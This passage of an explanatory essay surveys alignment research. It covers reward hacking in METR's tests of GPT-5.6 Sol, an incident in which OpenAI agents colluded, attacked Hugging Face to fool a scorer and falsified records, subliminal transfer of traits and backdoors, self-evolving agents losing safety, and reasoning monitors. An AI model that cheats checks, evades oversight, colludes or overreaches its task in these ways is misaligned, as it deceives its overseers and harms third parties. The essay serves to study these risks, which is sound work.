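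He therefore treats kindness from a chatbot as some evidence that it is not secretly callous, but kindness from a powerful agent of the other kind as almost no evidence. Such an agent may behave well only in the 95 per cent of situations where doing so serves its interests.

The distinction is persuasive, but it applies to systems that nobody has built. AlphaZero learned without human text but only plays board games, and the self-taught language models all began with pretraining, so they started with human norms. The practical question for these models is how much further RL can change them before those norms stop mattering. Byrnes thought in 2025 that RL had already introduced a small but growing amount of callous behaviour into language models.

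Byrnes claims that, without new techniques, the other kind of agent's kindness would almost certainly be an act, which is a stronger claim than his evidence supports. He gives good reasons not to assume that such an agent cares about people, but he does not show that training would nearly always produce one that secretly considers betraying them, and he reports no experiment that tests this.

### Does reward hacking limit itself?

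One reader commented on Byrnes's post that reward hacking may stop systems from becoming very capable. AlphaZero became superhuman in games whose rules it could not cheat, but research has no such rules. If a company set a million AI systems to do research with a flawed reward, they might produce papers that looked good but were wrong and programs that passed tests but did not work. Progress would stall until somebody solved reward hacking, and the solution might also help give AI systems good objectives.

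Byrnes answers that people can often tell whether something worked without knowing how to do it. Someone who knows nothing about making umbrellas can tell whether one keeps off the rain. So a company could tell an agent to earn a billion dollars and press a reward button only after the money had arrived and the accounts had been checked. This would need an agent that can learn from very rare rewards, which he expects anyway on the way to human-level AI. He compares this arrangement to controlling someone by being the only supplier of an addictive drug, and it would keep the agent productive only until the agent could take control of the rewards.

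The commenter objected that people who have to check everything lose most of the benefit of automation, and that a billion-dollar project leaves plenty of room for loopholes. That is a fair point about fraud, which can stay hidden long after the money arrives. Both the commenter and Byrnes expected developers to fix the obvious cheating of 2025's models fairly soon. They mainly disagreed about whether people can check the results of AI research well enough. The commenter thought checking was usually much easier than solving, but Byrnes thought this was untrue of research on AI objectives, where experts have failed to convince one another for years.

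Another reader argued that human feedback would stop a coach from enslaving its user long before the coach had the power to do so. The reader thought a more realistic failure than the one Byrnes chose was that the coach would learn some complicated stand-in for reward that goes wrong only in situations far outside its training. Byrnes replied that good learners do find strange strategies. Humans 100,000 years ago had no ice cream or video games, yet their descendants invented both, and both trigger innate human rewards very effectively.

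A third reader suggested Silver might reply that the proposal is incomplete, but researchers can improve it step by step before AI can do irreparable harm. This is probably the most important disagreement, because an incomplete plan is a reasonable place to start only if developers can recover from their first serious failure and try again.

### The model that cheated too much to measure

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol using its usual metric, the *50 per cent time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The test uses software tasks, over 100 of them according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. METR detected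 a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer.

| How METR treats the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its normal rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
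| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though the model's behavior was the same in each case. The first estimate would put the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer. METR considers none of the three reliable. Leaving out the attempts removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had tried.

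This counts against the view that reward hacking prevents high capability. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more than the other models METR had tested, yet it was still highly capable, though METR judged from other tests that it was not far beyond the best existing models. The reply to Byrnes may still be right about far more powerful systems, but developers evidently did not have to solve reward hacking to reach this level. The cheating did make it harder for people to tell how capable the model was.

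The results are weaker evidence about GPT-5.6 Sol's objectives. A model that had learned to aim for high scores would cheat in such tests, and so would one that had merely picked up bad programming habits. METR believes that the wording of the instructions also affects how often models cheat, which suggests that the behaviour depends partly on the situation. The test was designed to measure ability, so it could not distinguish between these explanations.

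METR found it reassuring that the model misbehaved openly. OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents in which the model tried to deceive people or get around restrictions, including some in which it told another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR reasoned that if OpenAI could catch these incidents, it would probably also catch more serious tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. The model may have been open partly because OpenAI avoids training on its written reasoning. Such training could teach the model to hide its intentions there.

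METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This concern is reasonable, because a fall in detected cheating is good news only if people know that they have not become worse at detecting it. OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

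### What the Hugging Face agents were after

A much larger case occurred the following month, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which an agent has to break into software and bring back a hidden string of text as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

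Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) puts GPT-5.6 Sol's share at roughly 5 per cent.

After reading the agents' messages and reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had broken in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The Decoder had reported in July that, according to OpenAI, they broke in to steal solutions to the test. But many of the agents were already confident that their own tasks had no solution, so a stolen answer key would not have helped them much.

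Within hours of making contact, the agents had found a general way to produce the required proof. They did not rely on it because they had read a paper about the test and believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the proof. Hundreds of agents attacked a company to get around this check. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the simple cheat would have worked.

This fits part of Byrnes's argument well. The agents expected oversight, treated it as an obstacle and planned around it. At least a fifth of the agents in the sample showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7 per cent falsified small parts of it. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents also knew that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active when it began quickly joined in. One agent recognised the activity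 as malicious and refused. Most of these models could state the norm because they had learned from human text, but they did not follow it.

The rest of the evidence fits Byrnes's picture less well. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that reasoned about altering records always meant to fool the scorer, not people. They left their reasoning where anyone with the full record could read it, and a planner hiding from its programmers would have been more careful. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and that the worst cases typically involved a misleading description attached to a malicious piece of code.

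Some agents risked ruining their own attempts by running experiments to get information for the group. Wijk and colleagues attribute this kind of cooperation partly to the agents' general inclination to help their "peers". However, the agents who recruited volunteers looked for those with little of their budget left, and told some that they had no score left to lose. An agent with no chance of passing gives up nothing by helping others, so these experiments do not clearly show that the agents valued the group above their own scores.

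A reader commenting on an investigator's essay for the blog Planned Obsolescence suggested the simpler explanation that the system was just trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the scorer had become useful ways to do so. OpenAI's name for the main model, "highly-persistent internal model", fits this explanation. If it is right, the agents had no lasting goal of attacking anybody. That is only partly comforting, because a persistent enough agent could find harmful ways to complete almost any task.

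A campaign can continue for days even if each agent's objective covers only its own attempt, so the length of this one does not show that the agents had a lasting objective. The agent that started the main message board passed its research to another agent with the same task and a larger budget, and new arrivals could read what earlier agents had written.

The agents' motives are also less certain than they look. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts and six days at OpenAI, so they relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis. They say the AI agents they used were often unreliable. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what influenced the agent. The researchers' agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.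 The Decoder reports that METR now wants independent researchers to trace the motives behind such incidents back to training.

To learn what the agents were pursuing, researchers would have to separate goals that normally go together, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin. They could give the same model an impossible task and promise full marks for reporting that it is impossible. If the model reports this and stops, the attack was probably a means to a score. If it keeps looking for ways to fool the scorer, it has learned a more lasting tendency to attack the scorer. Wijk and colleagues could not run such a test on the main model because they had no access to it, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers had no access either.

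## What do models pick up from data that no person wrote or checked?

Developers who cannot tell what a trained model is pursuing might try to control its training data instead. This is fairly easy with human text about a specific subject, because they can search for the subject and remove it. It is much harder when another model wrote the data, or when an agent gathers its own experience as it works. Such data can pass on habits to a model that nobody would notice by reading the data.

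### Removing a subject from the training text

After pretraining, developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. This protects poorly against misuse when anyone can download the weights, because a few hundred steps of further training are generally enough to undo it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model is harder to misuse if it never learned the dangerous material. They chose biological knowledge that might help somebody make a weapon, and measured how much of it a model had by asking fairly harmless questions on related topics.

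O'Brien and colleagues filtered the training data in two stages. A program first searched every document for words on a blocklist, which a Llama model had compiled from about 24,000 relevant documents. Documents that passed this check went straight into training, and a small classifier could then sort the rest by meaning. The stricter of two versions skipped the classifier and removed everything the blocklist had caught, which was 8.4 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.4 per cent of those used in a final phase of training. People chose the subject, and experts labelled some of the classifier's examples, but nobody had to read the documents that the filter removed.

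They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), with and without the filter. When the models rated each possible answer separately, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance on the dangerous subject. Their scores in other subjects did not noticeably fall. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training.

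To see whether the gap would last, O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Retraining on unrelated encyclopaedia text, as an innocent user might do, did not bring the knowledge back, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text.

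Those 305 million tokens are about 0.06 per cent of the model's original training data, and the retraining took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be finding good training text, since the collection they used is part of a set of data and tests that cost over $200,000 to make.

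The filter did not stop models from answering questions well when they were given the summary of a relevant paper, and an agent with a search tool could find such summaries itself. Circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood both retraining and a supplied passage. This weakness is less serious because, as O'Brien and colleagues point out, a person with the same search tool could read the passage without the model's help.

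Teaching the model falsehoods did not help either. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite the dangerous documents with wrong information, then trained the filtered models on the rewritten versions. This often raised their scores, perhaps because text that sounded like biology helped them guess. Multiple-choice tests are easy to game this way. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original four-option version of the test.

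This kind of filter may also work only for knowledge. Two other teams removed toxic and other harmful text from pretraining and found that their models were sometimes easier to trick, even with safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents, so a model that never sees those documents lacks the facts. They suggest that a tendency such as rudeness or eagerness to comply requires no precise knowledge and can develop from almost any data. This is speculation, and they tested only small models that had not been trained as chatbots. But it fits the fact that a model can pick up a tendency from another model without seeing a single document about it.

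### A love of cats in lists of numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with small open models. It has five steps:

1. The researchers tell one copy of a model, the *teacher*, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
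2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. They throw away every answer that contains anything except numbers, commas and spaces.
4. They train a second copy, the *student*, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often answers that it is the cat. The strength of the effect varies widely between animals and settings. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B named the wolf in 8.9 per cent of answers before training on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers and in 50.4 per cent afterwards. These figures exclude "wolverine", which such students also often gave as an answer.

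Someone who read all 10,000 lists would find nothing to remove, because no number means "wolf". Schrodi and colleagues, cited by Nief and colleagues, traced the effect to the places where teacher and student would choose different digits. When they left those digits out of the student's training, the effect disappeared. To find those digits, an inspector would need an unbiased copy of the teacher for comparison, and would still not know which animal the digits would lead the student to favour.

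### Why the two models need a common origin

According to *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (2026), the evidence for subliminal learning comes from pairs that began as the same model, and attempts to pass traits between different models have had mixed results. A short calculus argument shows why a common origin should matter.

Let *d* be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let the student start from the same weights without that change. For a given question, let *J* list how strongly each weight affects the answer. The teacher's answer then differs from the student's by about *J*·*d*. A training step that brings the student's answer closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by

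*η* · (*J*·*d*) · *J*

where *η* is the step size. Multiplying this change by *d* shows how far it goes in the teacher's direction. The result is *η* · (*J*·*d*)², which contains a square and so cannot be negative. Whatever the question is about, a small enough step never takes the student further from the teacher overall.

Suppose a toy model has two weights. Its answer to a number question is the first weight plus three times the second, and its fondness for cats is the first weight alone. The teacher's weights are higher than the student's by 0.2 and 0.1, so its answer is higher by 0.5. With *η* at 0.05, one step of training on that answer raises the student's weights by 0.025 and 0.075. The student's fondness for cats therefore rises by 0.025, even though the training question was only about numbers. In an unrelated model, the first weight might not affect fondness for cats, in which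 case the same step would not increase it.

But the student can move closer to the teacher overall and still move away from one of the teacher's traits. If the teacher's second weight were lower by 0.1 instead of higher, the teacher's answer would be 0.1 lower than the student's. Training would then reduce the student's preference for cats by 0.005, even though its weights as a whole moved closer to the teacher's. Real models have billions of weights and are trained over many steps, so this argument makes subliminal learning plausible but isn't enough to predict which traits will transfer.

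### How robust is the effect?

Nief and colleagues think subliminal learning is a by-product of *LoRA*, a cheap way of retraining a model. LoRA freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them:

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*) · *B* · *A*

*W*₀ is a table of original weights, *B* and *A* are two much smaller tables, *α* scales the correction, and *r*, the rank, sets the size of *B* and *A*. If *W*₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it holds 16 million weights, while at rank 8 the two small tables together hold 64,000. With so few numbers to adjust, the student may more easily shift slightly toward preferring wolves, which changes many digits at once, than learn the teacher's digits separately.

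The effect was strongest at medium ranks. The wolf's share of answers peaked at rank 32 and fell to 10.3 per cent at rank 512, close to where it had started. Cats transferred best at rank 8 and eagles at rank 64, while dolphins did not transfer at all. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, the effect disappeared.

The effect also depended on the opening instruction, which normally tells Qwen that it is Qwen. The students trained with that line, and when Nief and colleagues left it out of the test, the students named the wolf in at most 13.1 per cent of answers. For cats and eagles, switching off the learned correction at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. That seems fair, but the result should also worry anyone who tests models, because a tester who left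 out the opening line would have seen almost no sign of a preference that otherwise appeared in half the answers.

Calling the effect an artefact of LoRA may also make it sound less important than it is. Companies that let customers retrain models often use LoRA, and Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably through OpenAI's retraining service, whose method is not public. Other researchers have since found it in several more settings:

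- In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, a biased teacher reworded ordinary sentences, and strict checks removed any rewording that changed the meaning. Preference for dolphins still rose by 19.1 percentage points when the text had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18.1 points when its content contradicted the preference.
- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that rewordings passed a love of tigers to a Llama 3.1 model, though Nief and colleagues had found no effect in Llama 3.1 with numbers. A single *steering vector*, a fixed pattern in the model's internal activity that pushes its behaviour one way, carried the preference.
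- *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found the effect in all eight of its new retraining tasks. In one of them, summarising text, a love of whales transferred almost every time and a love of giraffes never did. These experiments also used LoRA.

A preference for whales is harmless, but researchers have also transferred more worrying traits. Developers often train a small, cheap agent on records of a more capable agent's work. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), researchers gave a teacher agent an unsafe habit, had it perform safe tasks that did not call for the habit, and removed every record containing suspicious keywords. A student agent trained on the remaining records still acquired the habit. A keyword filter is a weak test because the remaining records might still have shown the habit in other words, but developers do rely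 on this kind of filter.

*Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that student models picked up a tendency to hack, a *backdoor* (hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off) and two skills. One skill was predicting the outputs of a small random network, which the student could not have read about anywhere. This skill is closer to knowledge than a love of cats is, so the line that O'Brien and colleagues draw between knowledge and tendencies is probably not sharp. However, these results too depended on the exact set-up.

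The risk therefore seems greatest when developers retrain only part of a model on the output of a closely related one. Nief and colleagues' results with full training suggest that the risk is smaller in pretraining, where all the weights change and the text comes from many sources, but their models were small, so this conclusion is not yet reliable.

### Agents that change themselves

An agent can also produce its own data as it works. A *self-evolving agent* changes its own weights, memory, tools or workflow based on its experience. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) tested all four kinds of change and found that each could make an agent less safe.

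To study changes to weights, Shao and colleagues compared models that had trained on tasks they made themselves, including several Qwen models from the Absolute Zero project, with the models they started from. The self-trained models consistently did worse on standard tests of how models handle harmful requests. When the researchers repeated the Absolute Zero training and tested two models every 10 steps, safety declined gradually over the 200 steps. The Absolute Zero Reasoner's worrying outputs had lacked this kind of before-and-after comparison, though this one covers the project's Qwen models and not the Llama model that produced those outputs.

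But some of the starting models had only been through pretraining, so nobody had deliberately taught them to refuse. Their decline may partly show that they became more willing to follow any request. The evidence is clearer for a self-trained agent that operates a computer. Before its self-training, it refused some harmful instructions and avoided clicking on phishing sites, but afterwards it did neither.

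To study changes to memory, Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through a set of ordinary software problems three times and write down strategies that had helped. With access to these notes, the agent refused far fewer requests for harmful code, although its weights had not changed. In another experiment, a system built on Qwen2.5-72B repeatedly rearranged its own workflow to score better on coding problems. The best version wrote three solutions and combined them. When the request was for harmful code, the combining step tended to choose the most detailed solution, which could also be the most dangerous.

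| What the agent changed | Result on harmful coding requests | Before | After | After a simple fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Produced working harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Produced working harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The fixes were short instructions. One told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, and the other added a reminder to pay attention to safety to the combining step. Both helped, but neither restored the original level. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's share of safe answers only from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent.

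An agent can also learn a bad shortcut from its memory. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds. Its behaviour was steady when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds earn high ratings, and shortly afterwards, at about round 60, its behaviour suddenly became much worse. A related test used 40 hand-written cases. In one, a medical agent whose memory linked reassurance with good ratings told a patient who had been shot to breathe deeply. Leading models chose the action with the best past ratings over the user's interests in more than 60 per cent of cases.

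This is reward hacking without any training. It resembles the case of the flattering fitness coach, except that here a single generous customer was enough to start it. A person reading the record of that refund would see a satisfied customer and might well approve it as a good example.

The tool experiments are weaker evidence about self-change because neither compared an agent with an earlier version of itself. In one test, agents wrote a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one, and on average 65.5 per cent of the second tasks went wrong. One agent, for example, built a tool to remove names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records, where it left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. In a separate test, Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in popular software projects, and even the best model rejected only 7.3 per cent of the projects.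 Both results show that agents are careless about code, but they may have been careless from the start.

### Why harmless experience makes agents less careful

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind Absolute Zero, looked for the cause of this decline. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the web and in simulated households. The agents first did harmless tasks and stored what they learned, then received harmful tasks along with their three most relevant memories. All seven models carried out more of the harmful tasks than they had before gaining this experience, on all three safety tests.

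Long prompts can confuse a model, whatever they contain. To rule out length as the explanation, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues replaced the memories with uninformative text of the same length, added to the agents' instructions. The table shows how often five of the models carried out harmful tasks on the web.

| Model | No memories | With memories | Extra text of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
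| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The extra text made almost no difference, so the content of the memories must have caused most of the decline. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues attribute it to what they call execution bias. Memories of finished tasks show an agent how to proceed, but hardly ever when to stop. Adding more memories made the agents worse, and the decline did not reverse in runs of more than 800 steps.

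They also read through cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Sometimes the memory contained a step that is harmless in most situations but not in this one, such as lighting something in a house. Sometimes it contained only a general routine, such as opening a container and putting an object in it. In the rest, the memory just showed the agent how to format its commands, and the agent had looked safe before only because it had failed at the task. These made up 39 per cent of the cases for Claude in the household test, so part of the measured decline in safety is a gain in competence. That is not very reassuring, because the agent still does harm when it completes a harmful task.

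Zhao, Zhang and colleagues mixed 50 harmful tasks into the agents' experience and controlled what the agents remembered about them. Memories of carrying out these tasks made GPT-4o steadily less safe, while memories of refusing them largely prevented the decline. However, memories of refusing also made the agent less successful at harmless tasks, because it began to turn some of them down. For example, an agent that remembers refusing to open a stranger's email may also refuse to open its user's own.

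### Did the self-changes cause the failures?

Agents behave differently from run to run, even on the same task, so a changed agent may fail for reasons unrelated to the change. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) argue that the earlier study by Shao and colleagues compared overall failure rates without showing that the agents' changes to themselves, rather than chance or something else, had caused particular failures.

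The criticism applies to some of the experiments more than others. In the tests where Shao and colleagues wrote the memories by hand, the models made no unsafe choices when they had no memory, so the memories clearly mattered. But these tests do not show how often agents would form such memories on their own.

Das and colleagues gave each self-changing agent a twin that could not change. Both worked as a personal assistant for a fictional user, with 89 files of emails, calendars, bank records and health data. The self-changing agent could revise its standing instructions, its handling of memory or its tools while doing ordinary tasks, but its weights stayed fixed. The researchers then stopped the changes and gave both agents new tasks that they could complete safely. The agents ran on Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.6 Luna.

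The self-changing agents learned something useful, completing 47.2 per cent of the final tasks against 35.7 per cent for their twins. They also failed the safety check in 316 of 720 tests, while the twins never failed it.

That contrast is far less impressive than it looks, because Das and colleagues searched for it. They began with safety tests that an unchanged agent had passed. A program then rewrote each task up to five times to find versions in which the changed agent failed and its twin did not. This is a sensible way to find out what can go wrong, but it is little help in estimating how often things go wrong in ordinary use.

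The figures for all the task versions that the program tried are more informative. The self-changing agents failed 1,105 of their 3,435 attempts (about 32 per cent), and their twins failed 833 of the same number (about 24 per cent).

| Outcome on the same task version | Number |
|---|---|
| Both agents failed | 591 |
| Only the self-changing agent failed | 514 |
| Only the unchanging twin failed | 242 |

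Chance would rarely produce so large a difference. Self-change therefore made failures more common, but the unchanging twins still failed three quarters as often as the changed agents. These figures come from a search for failures in the changed agents, so the true effect may be smaller. Kimi K2.5 judged all the results, although it was one of the models tested. Das and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison tests self-change as a whole and cannot prove which change caused the failures. That would require a twin that differed only in that one change.

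Still, many of the changes are easy to recognise as mistakes. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, though it should have hidden them by default. Others turned a preference from one task into a rule for all future tasks. Failures occurred in 56 per cent of the final tests when agents could revise their tools, compared with 39 per cent when they could revise their standing instructions and 37 per cent when they could revise their memory.

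### What to check when the data look clean

O'Brien and colleagues' filter worked because the dangerous facts were in particular documents, and a program could find most of those documents by their words. A subliminal trait is spread thinly over thousands of examples, none of which mentions it. A self-evolving agent may learn from entirely good experience and still go wrong by applying it where it does not belong. Reading the data more carefully would help catch dangerous facts, but it probably would not help with the other two problems.

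If a model wrote the data, developers can examine that model instead of the data. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests recording which model produced each dataset and testing that model for bad traits. Using a teacher from a different model family may also help, given the mixed results between families. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* describes STIFLE, a method that identified and blocked hidden traits without making the student worse at its task.

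Researchers can also look for the trait in the student's weights. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from a teacher model biased towards one animal, then used the students to guide an image generator, which drew that animal more often. Their "weight lens" identified the trait of nearly every student from its weights alone, including traits that never appeared in the images. The results are promising, but the researchers knew they had planted a trait, and a developer would have to look for one without knowing whether it was there.

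None of this would protect a self-evolving agent, because it has no biased teacher to find and its weights may not have changed. Someone has to test it again after it changes, or watch it at work. Das and colleagues built a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning before the agent acts. In tests on Kimi K2.5, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90 per cent of the harmful outputs when the agent had changed its instructions or memory, but only 55 per cent when the agent had changed its tools. An agent's reasoning about using a tool it wrote earlier can be innocent, so the monitor will miss any harm in the tool unless it also reads the tool's code.

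## What can take the place of human judgement in training?

Das and colleagues' monitor is a model that judges another model, and developers now use such judges at nearly every stage of training. The judges save money, and Yang and colleagues add that human feedback may teach a model little once the model does a task as well as people can. Some substitutes for human judgement only apply rules that people wrote, while others also invent the tasks, rewrite the data or design the training.

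People still have to check whatever replaces human judgement. A model used as a judge may have the same blind spots as the model it judges, and the model being trained may learn to get high scores from the judge instead of doing well. If people test the finished model, it may detect the test and behave better than usual.

### Principles that people write and a model applies

In 2022, researchers at Anthropic wanted a chatbot that avoided harmful answers, but they did not want to pay people to label answers as harmful. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced those labels with a short list of principles. Their method has six steps:

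1. A model that people have trained only to be helpful receives a request meant to provoke it, such as one for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. It often complies.
2. The researchers show it one of 16 principles, picked at random, and ask it to criticise its own answer. It points out that this would invade the neighbour's privacy.
3. The model rewrites the answer. It repeats the criticism and rewriting, producing four revisions in all.
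4. A pretrained model learns to imitate the revised answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
5. This new model writes two answers to each provoking request, and a separate model picks the better one according to a principle. One principle asks which answer "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.
6. These choices train a reward model, and RL then proceeds as in RLHF.

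The last two steps are called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, but people still did much of the work. They wrote the principles and 42,496 of the 182,831 provoking requests. They also made all 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness, about 43 per cent of the comparisons used to train the reward model.

Crowdworkers who talked to the finished chatbot found it less harmful than one trained on human labels of harm. The comparison was not quite fair, because the human-trained chatbot had learned one standard and was tested on another. It had learned to give evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", probably because raters in the earlier project had rewarded them. For the new test, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained the objection. The human-trained chatbot's evasiveness is still a good example of how training on human judgement can teach a model something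 its developers did not want.

Bai and colleagues found that many of the model's criticisms were inaccurate or overstated, so reading them would have been a poor way to check its work. The revised answers were still generally less harmful.

The chatbot also learned to give answers that the judge preferred, even when they were flawed. When RL went on too long, it became overly harsh or added the same comforting phrases to most sensitive answers, telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The judge's confidence made the problem worse. When it reasoned step by step before choosing, it almost always gave its choice a probability near 100 per cent. Under the usual formula for reward models, a 99 per cent preference requires the scores of two answers to differ by 4.6 points, while a 60 per cent preference requires a difference of only 0.4. Bai and colleagues therefore kept these preferences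 between 40 and 60 per cent, and the chatbot's answers became less extreme.

Developers have since moved from short lists to long documents, which OpenAI calls a Model Spec and Anthropic a constitution. They also use these documents differently from the lists. In deliberative alignment, as Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) describe it in *SIGMA*, a model is given the specification and reasons about the relevant sections as it answers requests. Developers then train the model on that reasoning and those answers with the specification removed, so that it has to learn the principles rather than look them up.

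The wording of the specification strongly affects how the model behaves. Zhang and colleagues trained the same model with several versions. The one that covered only safety reduced misbehaviour most, but the model's score on harmless tasks fell from 76.6 to 66.8. A version that only listed the principles' titles worked less well than one that explained them. The people who write a specification therefore influence the model's answers even if they never read them.

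### A model that judges itself

Zhang and colleagues at Apple and Johns Hopkins University also tested how much a model could do with little more than a specification. They adapted their specification partly from Anthropic's constitution and added a short list of subject areas and possible threats. In their method, SIGMA, a single model writes the training tasks, checks them, answers them and marks the answers. They used Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights.

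Qwen first sketched 935 situations in which an AI system could behave well or badly. It then tried eight times to turn each one into a pair of tasks that differ in one important fact. In an invented example, a manager asks an office assistant to send out a list of salaries, and the two tasks differ in whether the personnel department has approved this. For each task, Qwen also wrote a *rubric* (a list of specific things a good answer should do) and examples of good and bad answers.

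Each pair had to pass three checks, all of which Qwen carried out:

- The good example had to satisfy the rubric, and the bad ones had to fail the parts they were meant to fail.
- The rubric and the good example had to agree with the specification.
- When Qwen tried the tasks itself, at least one of its answers had to fail, so that the pair was not too easy.

If a pair failed, Qwen received an explanation and could revise it. The 7,480 attempts eventually produced 7,137 pairs.

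Zhang and colleagues used the tasks in two ways. In the simpler one, Qwen answered each task 16 times with the specification in view. It then trained on the answer that best met the rubric, provided that the answer fully satisfied the specification. In the other, RL used the reward

*r* = (share of rubric items met) × (share of specification sections followed)

An answer that meets four of five rubric items and follows six of the specification's eight sections earns 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.

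The tests came from other researchers. Lower scores are better except in the second and last rows. AgentHarm measures how far a model uses tools to carry out harmful requests. In Agentic Misalignment, an email assistant faces replacement and could resort to blackmail, leaking secrets or murder.

| Test | Before training | Trained on its best answers | Trained by RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm, harmful tasks | 22.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 |
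| AgentHarm, harmless tasks | 76.6 | 76.7 | 76.9 |
| Agentic Misalignment | 79.1 | 3.8 | 9.0 |
| Power-seeking behaviour | 56.6 | 19.7 | 28.9 |
| Keeps to the truth when the user objects | 84.2 | 86.3 | 85.9 |

The fall from 79.1 to 3.8 is striking because Qwen had trained only on single answers to written dilemmas, while the tests required it to act over many steps. A version of deliberative alignment that used simpler self-written tasks scored 11.6. Much of the improvement depends on the model reasoning before it acts. With reasoning switched off, the best-answer version scored 38.4 on Agentic Misalignment.

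The power-seeking result is less impressive than it looks, because a low score on that test may only mean that the model is doing less of what it is asked. Switching off reasoning in the *untrained* model lowered its score from 56.6 to 17.1, better than either trained version, because it refused more requests.

SIGMA is the clearest case of a judge that shares the learner's blind spots. Suppose Qwen wrongly treats any colleague's "fine by me" as permission to send out the salaries. It will write a rubric that accepts this, confirm that the rubric fits the specification, and reward itself for sending the list. No step would expose the mistake. If a judge misses 10 of 100 bad answers, an independent second judge with the same error rate would catch 9 of those, but one that makes the same mistakes might catch none. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method amplifies the model's interpretation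 of the specification, including any flaws in the document.

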